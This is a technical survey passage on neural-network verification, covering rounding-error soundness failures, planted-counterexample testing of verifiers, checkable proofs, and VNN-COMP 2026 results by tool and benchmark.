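Jia and Rinard tried 32 images per dataset on each of five implementations in PyTorch, a common deep-learning library. They found a contradiction in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The implementation based on the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but less accurately, had contradictions in 32 of its 64 cases. Because the search deliberately produced borderline images, these figures are not error rates for ordinary test images.

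CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but its looser bounds proved none of the darkened ones robust, so it produced no false proofs for them. Jia and Rinard could still get a false proof from CROWN by building a network themselves. In exact arithmetic, the network's last neuron never becomes active in the ball, and the network predicts the rival class only if that neuron's output exceeds 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved the network robust, but rounding errors pushed the output above 10⁻⁷ in all five implementations. Extra layers could multiply the scores by 10⁷ to make them look normal.

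In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) instead exploited rounding errors in the integer-programming solver to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Both results matter most when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

### Allowing for rounding errors

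A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This outward rounding ensures that the computed range contains the exact one. To cover the deployed network as well, the verifier must widen each range by the largest rounding error that network could make.

For a sum of n numbers in single precision, this error is at most about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the limit is about 4. The verifier could then only place the score between −3 and 5, so it would return "unknown" instead of "robust". For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the limit is 0.06, but the actual error is usually far smaller.

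PyRAT's developers describe it as sound in floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU (Ladner and colleagues). They do not make this claim for GPUs, which PyRAT also uses for large networks.

Jia and Rinard point out that any such guarantee depends on how the deployed program does its arithmetic. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or to lower-precision hardware can invalidate it, so they suggest documenting which implementations a verifier's results cover. They also reject proving robustness at radius 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, because the effect of rounding isn't guaranteed to stay within that small margin. In the two-neuron example, the left-to-right program fails at every radius.

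An exact solver would avoid rounding but would probably be slow. Its results would also hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard found no deep-learning library that offers it.

Another option is to restrict the network's numbers. If all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of 1/16, and all constant terms are multiples of 1/256, then every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. If the program's error in computing a sum is below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. The verifier and the deployed program can then work with the same function, although training robust networks of this kind is less well studied.

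### Planting counterexamples to find bugs

A bug can also make a verifier give a false proof. Such bugs are difficult to notice on hard problems, because nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every property in a set of vision transformer problems, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore created problems with known counterexamples. Verifiers usually run an attack first, so the counterexamples had to be hard for attacks to find. For each of 26 small networks, they generated ten random inputs and chose a counterexample near the edge of the ball around each input. They then trained the network with two losses. The first trains it to misclassify the chosen counterexamples, but only by a small margin, because a larger margin would make them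 easier to find. The second is an adversarial training loss, which removes counterexamples elsewhere in the ball.

Training on only the latest attack often undid earlier progress, so the adversarial loss used the perturbations from the last 300 epochs. Zhou and colleagues then discarded every counterexample that strong attacks could find, including an attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start. This left 206 of the original 260. On two networks, the distance from the counterexamples to the nearest correctly classified point averaged less than 0.001, while the balls had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

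| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

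α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows averaged by a pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver.

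No verifier gave a false proof on the ReLU networks with only fully connected or convolutional layers. This is encouraging but does not prove that the verifiers are sound, since a verifier that times out also passes the test.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

The verification competition penalises errors heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. If tools disagree, the one that answers "not robust" must supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report the following counts for the main track in 2026:

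| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, are not in the list. The counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not directly measure soundness. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples made them invalid, and has since fixed it.

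A low error count can also be misleading. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its "robust" answers are not proofs. It still has only two recorded errors, because the organisers can count a false "robust" answer only if they know the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample.

#### Which counterexamples count

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the stated constraints by at most a fixed tolerance. This allowed for rounding errors, but it also enlarged the ball. For example, the two-neuron network is robust at ε = 0.49999. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the inputs, a tool could submit (0.50004, 0), which lies just outside the ball and has a margin of −0.00008. The organisers would then have to accept both "robust" and "not robust" as correct.

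Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the specified set. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks, and check the output. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly, it disproves any "robust" answer from another tool. If the output misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but tools that answered "robust" are not penalised.

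Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points. At (0.49999, 0), the margin is 0.00002, so the rival loses by less than the tolerance. But the organisers no longer treat such a point as proof that the network is not robust. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since the reference program also makes rounding errors.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A "robust" answer is harder to check, but the verifier can output a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a typical verifier is too complex to verify directly, but that verifying the proof checker is enough.

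*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes such a proof as a tree of cases like the one that branch and bound explores. Each case at the end of a branch comes with a certificate that it contains no counterexample. The certificate is a set of non-negative weights. Adding up the case's linear inequalities with these weights gives a contradiction, such as 1 ≤ 0.8. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever the inequalities have no solution.

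For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, the leaves are the three cases that branch and bound closed. A counterexample needs g ≤ 0, so the ReLU outputs must satisfy 1 ≤ y₁ + y₂. This contradicts the facts in each row.

| Leaf | Facts used | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | y₁ = 0, y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.4, x₁ ≤ 0.4 and −x₂ ≤ 0.4 (weight 1/2 each) | 1 ≤ 0.8 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = 0, x₁ ≤ 0.4, x₂ ≤ 0.4 | 1 ≤ 0.8 |
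| Both neurons active | y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 0.4 (weight 2) | 1 ≤ 0.8 |

The checker adds up the inequalities and confirms that the leaves cover both sides of every split. It does not have to search or divide. It also has to check the upper line for y₂ in the first row. That line depends on the range of neuron 2's pre-activation, so the proof must record how the verifier derived such ranges.

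Rounding errors in the verifier do not make this method unsound. Slightly wrong weights may leave a term such as 10⁻⁷·x₁, which the checker can bound using the range of x₁. If the weights are too far off to give a contradiction, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

The checker can still contain errors. Marabou's original checker is written in C++, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes that its floating-point calculations also raise doubts about its reliability. The paper presents a new version in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and formally proves the mathematics behind it, including its use of the Farkas lemma. The project's earlier paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes faster modes that use unverified data structures or accept parts of a proof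 without checking them.

A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it does not automatically cover the deployed network. An exact checker would correctly accept a proof that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, although the deployed program may round 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and return 0. The proof would cover that program only if its inequalities accounted for the program's rounding errors.

### The size of the proofs

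Proofs of robustness can be very large. Reluplex's proofs for the aircraft networks involved about 37,000 splits each, so each would have about as many leaves. For a network with 300 neurons, storing one weight per neuron at each leaf would take about 11 million numbers, not counting the derived ranges.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that storing the proof takes a lot of memory and that the verifier has to switch off optimisations the proof format does not support. To shorten proofs, they propose using abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one constructed so that if it is safe, the original is too.

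*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead shortens existing proofs. Much of their size comes from intermediate results that the verifier records. The paper's best algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

Such savings help in practice, but they cannot keep every proof short unless NP = coNP, as Isac and colleagues also note. If each additional variable doubles the size of the tree, even an 82% reduction offsets the growth from only two more variables.

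Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for the competition is to require proofs for "robust" answers. Until it does, its results depend partly on whether another tool or a planted counterexample reveals a false answer.

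## What current verifiers can solve

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives the broadest picture of what verifiers can do. Its organisers run every entered tool on the same problems with fixed time limits. Ladner and colleagues report that the best of the 13 tools in 2026 solved 94% of the problems in the main track. That share depends heavily on which problems the participants chose. Difficulty also varied widely between networks, and tools that could handle networks with millions of parameters failed on some with a few hundred.

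### How the competition scores a tool

An instance consists of a network, a property to verify and a time limit. For example, a verifier might have 100 seconds to determine whether a particular MNIST classifier is robust around one image at a given radius. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Its proposer sets the time limits, which should total at most six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this. A benchmark with many instances therefore has little time for each. The 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers have 20 seconds each, while the 18 instances about VGG-16, a large image classifier, have 20 minutes each on average.

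Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. The others have fewer cores but include a GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten of the 13 tools used the machine with the larger GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 for no answer, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. Speed does not matter as long as the tool finishes within the time limit. For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by those of the best tool and multiply by 100, counting negative results as 0, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

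A score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by finding counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness for any of the other nine.

### The 2026 results

The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances solved |
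|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 (59%) |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

Ladner and colleagues list 24 benchmarks, but one of their tables shows 25 for Vibecheck. The two leaders' scores on those listed benchmarks add up to their totals, so 24 is the right number.

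The percentages are less reliable than they look because the sentence classifiers make up almost a third of all instances. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91% and SuperSimple's from 46% to 32%.

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. It failed on 209 instances overall, and 199 of these come from just six benchmarks of image classifiers. Such networks have thousands of inputs, which makes it impractical to split the input ball into small boxes.

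SuperSimple, the baseline that only runs an attack and propagates linear bounds, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most counterexamples in the competition are therefore easy to find, and the stronger tools are better mainly at finding proofs. Kaulen also built SuperSimple to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. The malware classifiers are one example, since it solved 149 of 150 instances.

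Some answers in the "proofs" column carry weaker guarantees. For some larger networks, NNV's developers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that they acknowledge gives only probabilistic guarantees. The scoring does not distinguish these answers from proofs.

#### A verifier written with a coding assistant

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines known methods, including linear bounds with optimised slopes, zonotopes and integer programming, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they think may be original. It received no penalties in the main track and solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which has been in development for years.

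This is a strong result for a new tool, but Bak already had experience from creating nnenum, which has competed for years. Vibecheck's success suggests that experts can now quickly build a competitive verifier from published methods. It is unclear whether someone without that background could do the same, or would notice a subtle bug in the generated code.

### Network size and difficulty

The table compares eight benchmarks by size and by the number of instances each tool solved. The inputs are the coordinates that can vary.

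| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 65 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 0 |
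| ReluSplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to 3,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 94 | 52 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 33 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0 |

PyRAT solved 15 of the 18 instances for VGG-16, the largest network, but only eight of the 80 for the controller-stability network, which has just 275 parameters, and all eight were counterexamples. The small network combines a controller, a model of a flying quadrotor and a function used to prove stability. The property covers rings around the target state instead of a small ball around one point, so more neurons can be unstable. Some tools may also have lacked support for parts of this benchmark, so PyRAT's result does not measure difficulty alone.

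#### Few inputs

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so verifiers can split the input ranges. When Katz and colleagues first checked properties of these networks in 2017, some checks took days and others did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances of the same problems, each within the limit of 116 seconds. PyRAT's proofs for the first 45 instances took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

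The lattice networks have even fewer inputs. Several tools solved all 32 instances, although the largest of these networks has thousands of times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Most of its weights are zero, which also makes it easier to verify.

#### Few changed pixels

VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel in a photograph. In some instances only one pixel may change, and in others every value may change.

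The first layer applies 64 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, at every position in the image. Changing one colour value therefore affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others keep the same value and are stable. The affected area grows in later layers, but the verifier still starts with far fewer unstable neurons than one would expect from the network's size.

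α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, including those that allow every value to change. However, Ladner and colleagues do not state how much each value may change, so these proofs do not establish that VGG-16 is robust at a radius anyone would care about.

#### Formulas turned into networks

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into verification problems. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and the largest possible network has 700 hidden neurons.

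The network has two outputs. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if the formula is true. The second output is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and keep the second at or below 0, so it must be a satisfying assignment.

Eight tools found a counterexample for all 50 satisfiable formulas. Three of them, NNV, n2v and ACT, proved robustness for at most one of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. This matches the theory, in which counterexamples are short but proofs of robustness may be very long.

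α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. That does not conflict with NP-hardness, since 100 variables is small for this kind of problem. A modern SAT solver typically handles a random formula of that size in a fraction of a second.

#### The same function with more unstable neurons

The ReluSplitter benchmark contains networks from four older benchmarks, along with equivalent versions in which the ReluSplitter tool has made stable neurons unstable. Verifiers have three times the original time limit on the rewritten versions.

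Of the 120 instances, 24 have a counterexample, and SuperSimple found all 24. It proved only 28 of the other 96 properties and PyRAT proved 70, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96. Rewriting a network barely affects attacks, because they depend only on the function it computes, but it can affect proofs, which depend on how the network computes that function.

Rewriting also adds neurons and parameters, so the benchmark does not hold size constant. It still shows that two networks with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

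### How the choice of problems affects the results

Benchmark creators remove some images first, so the share of benchmark instances that a verifier solves usually differs from the share of images it could certify.

For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that ordinary CROWN could already certify and kept some with known adversarial examples, which make up about 18% of the instances. SuperSimple relies on CROWN and its optimised version, so this selection partly explains why it proved none of these properties. It would certify some images in the full test set. The team filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way.

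For the certifiably trained networks, Kaulen selected instances by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. It had already timed out after 1,000 seconds on 18 of the 60 instances. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38, a number that depends directly on how many unsolved instances Kaulen included.

#### Small changes to the input

Results also depend on the perturbation radius. The vision transformers are tested on changes of only 1/255, one step of pixel brightness. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor object classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances, 93 of them with proofs, but the camera typically moves only a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates 0.00025 degrees. The traffic-sign benchmark uses radii from 1 to 15 brightness steps, and no tool produced a proof on it. Those networks also round their internal values to −1 or 1, so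 the larger radii may not be the only reason.

#### Tools adapted to known problems

Fifteen of the 24 benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, so developers have had time to study these networks and tune their tools to them. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no such tuning, but Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as one of their goals for future competitions.

The participants also choose the main track, which contains every benchmark that at least half of them vote for. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including the CIFAR-100, vision-transformer and controller benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also had the best score on most of the others, so the team's first place is still valid. However, a user with a new type of network and no time to tune the tool should expect worse results than those in the table.

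#### Would more time help?

The TinyImageNet results suggest that slightly longer time limits would change little. With 100 seconds per instance, Vibecheck completed 139 proofs, found 39 counterexamples and left 22 instances unsolved. Nearly all the proofs took less than 40 seconds. If most of the unsolved instances needed only a little more computation, more proofs should have finished between 40 and 100 seconds. Branch and bound often finishes quickly or runs out of time, because each additional level of splits can double the number of cases.

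### Comparison with 2025

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The rules for points, time limits and hardware were almost the same, but the total scores are not comparable. The 2025 main track had 16 benchmarks instead of 24, and each score depends on the best tool of that year.

NeuralSAT allows a partial comparison because both reports list the same version of its code. It fell from second place to fourth, partly because of penalties. The 86 penalties it received on the sentence classifiers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If NeuralSAT had given no answer on those 86 instances, it would have scored 89 points there and finished just ahead of PyRAT. Its drop is therefore weak evidence of how much the other tools improved at finding proofs.

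Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Without them, the clearest evidence of progress comes from old problems that have stayed the same, such as the ACAS Xu properties.

### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size because their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply exponential functions. These operations remain nonlinear even after the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, so it must also bound the products and exponentials, and may have to split their ranges.

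The competition's two vision transformers are tiny, with two and three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. They classify 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. The team had removed the images that a simpler method could certify, so the share of properties proved over all images would be different.

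ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. It received no penalty, but a false proof would be difficult to detect because the team had removed every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. Marabou's unsound results on vision transformers in 2023 and ACT's seven penalties on another benchmark are reasons for caution. ACT's 200 claimed proofs also lowered α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5, because scores are relative to the best tool.

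A larger example is a benchmark of networks that generate images of a road with a vehicle ahead. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers. Each generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network uses the image to estimate the distance to the vehicle, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 instances, eight with proofs and 12 with counterexamples, but the five inputs could vary only within small ranges.

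The sentence-classifier benchmark verifies a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, not the language model that helps create its inputs. That model, a transformer called Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the network receives only 30 such numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings with a similar meaning. A proof covers every point in that box, but a new rewording may fall outside it and so have no guarantee.

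No GPT-style language model appeared among the 2026 benchmarks. NeuralSAT's developers are working towards verifying such models with a method called ZonoGPT.

### Verification on several GPUs

Larger networks also require more memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests a way to split a network's storage across two GPUs. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Both GPUs assemble the full matrix just before a layer is needed and discard it afterward. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU.

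For a network with eight layers of 4,096 neurons, this reduced CROWN's peak memory per GPU from 16.7 to 10.2 gigabytes. The saving disappeared when the verifier optimised slopes during branch and bound, because both GPUs still had to store all the slopes. In one MNIST network, the slopes for a large batch of cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes, while the weights took up 1.5 megabytes.

The experiments include one completed proof for a competition network. It shows that the larger CIFAR-100 classifier, which has 19 convolutional and two fully connected layers, is locally robust around a single image, but the paper does not state the radius. α-CROWN found the proof on two GPUs without splitting any neurons. It also found the proof on a single GPU, which used slightly less memory than each of the two. The multi-GPU method also ran ten rounds of branch and bound on one of the small vision transformers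 and matched the single-GPU result, but the paper reports no completed proof for that network.
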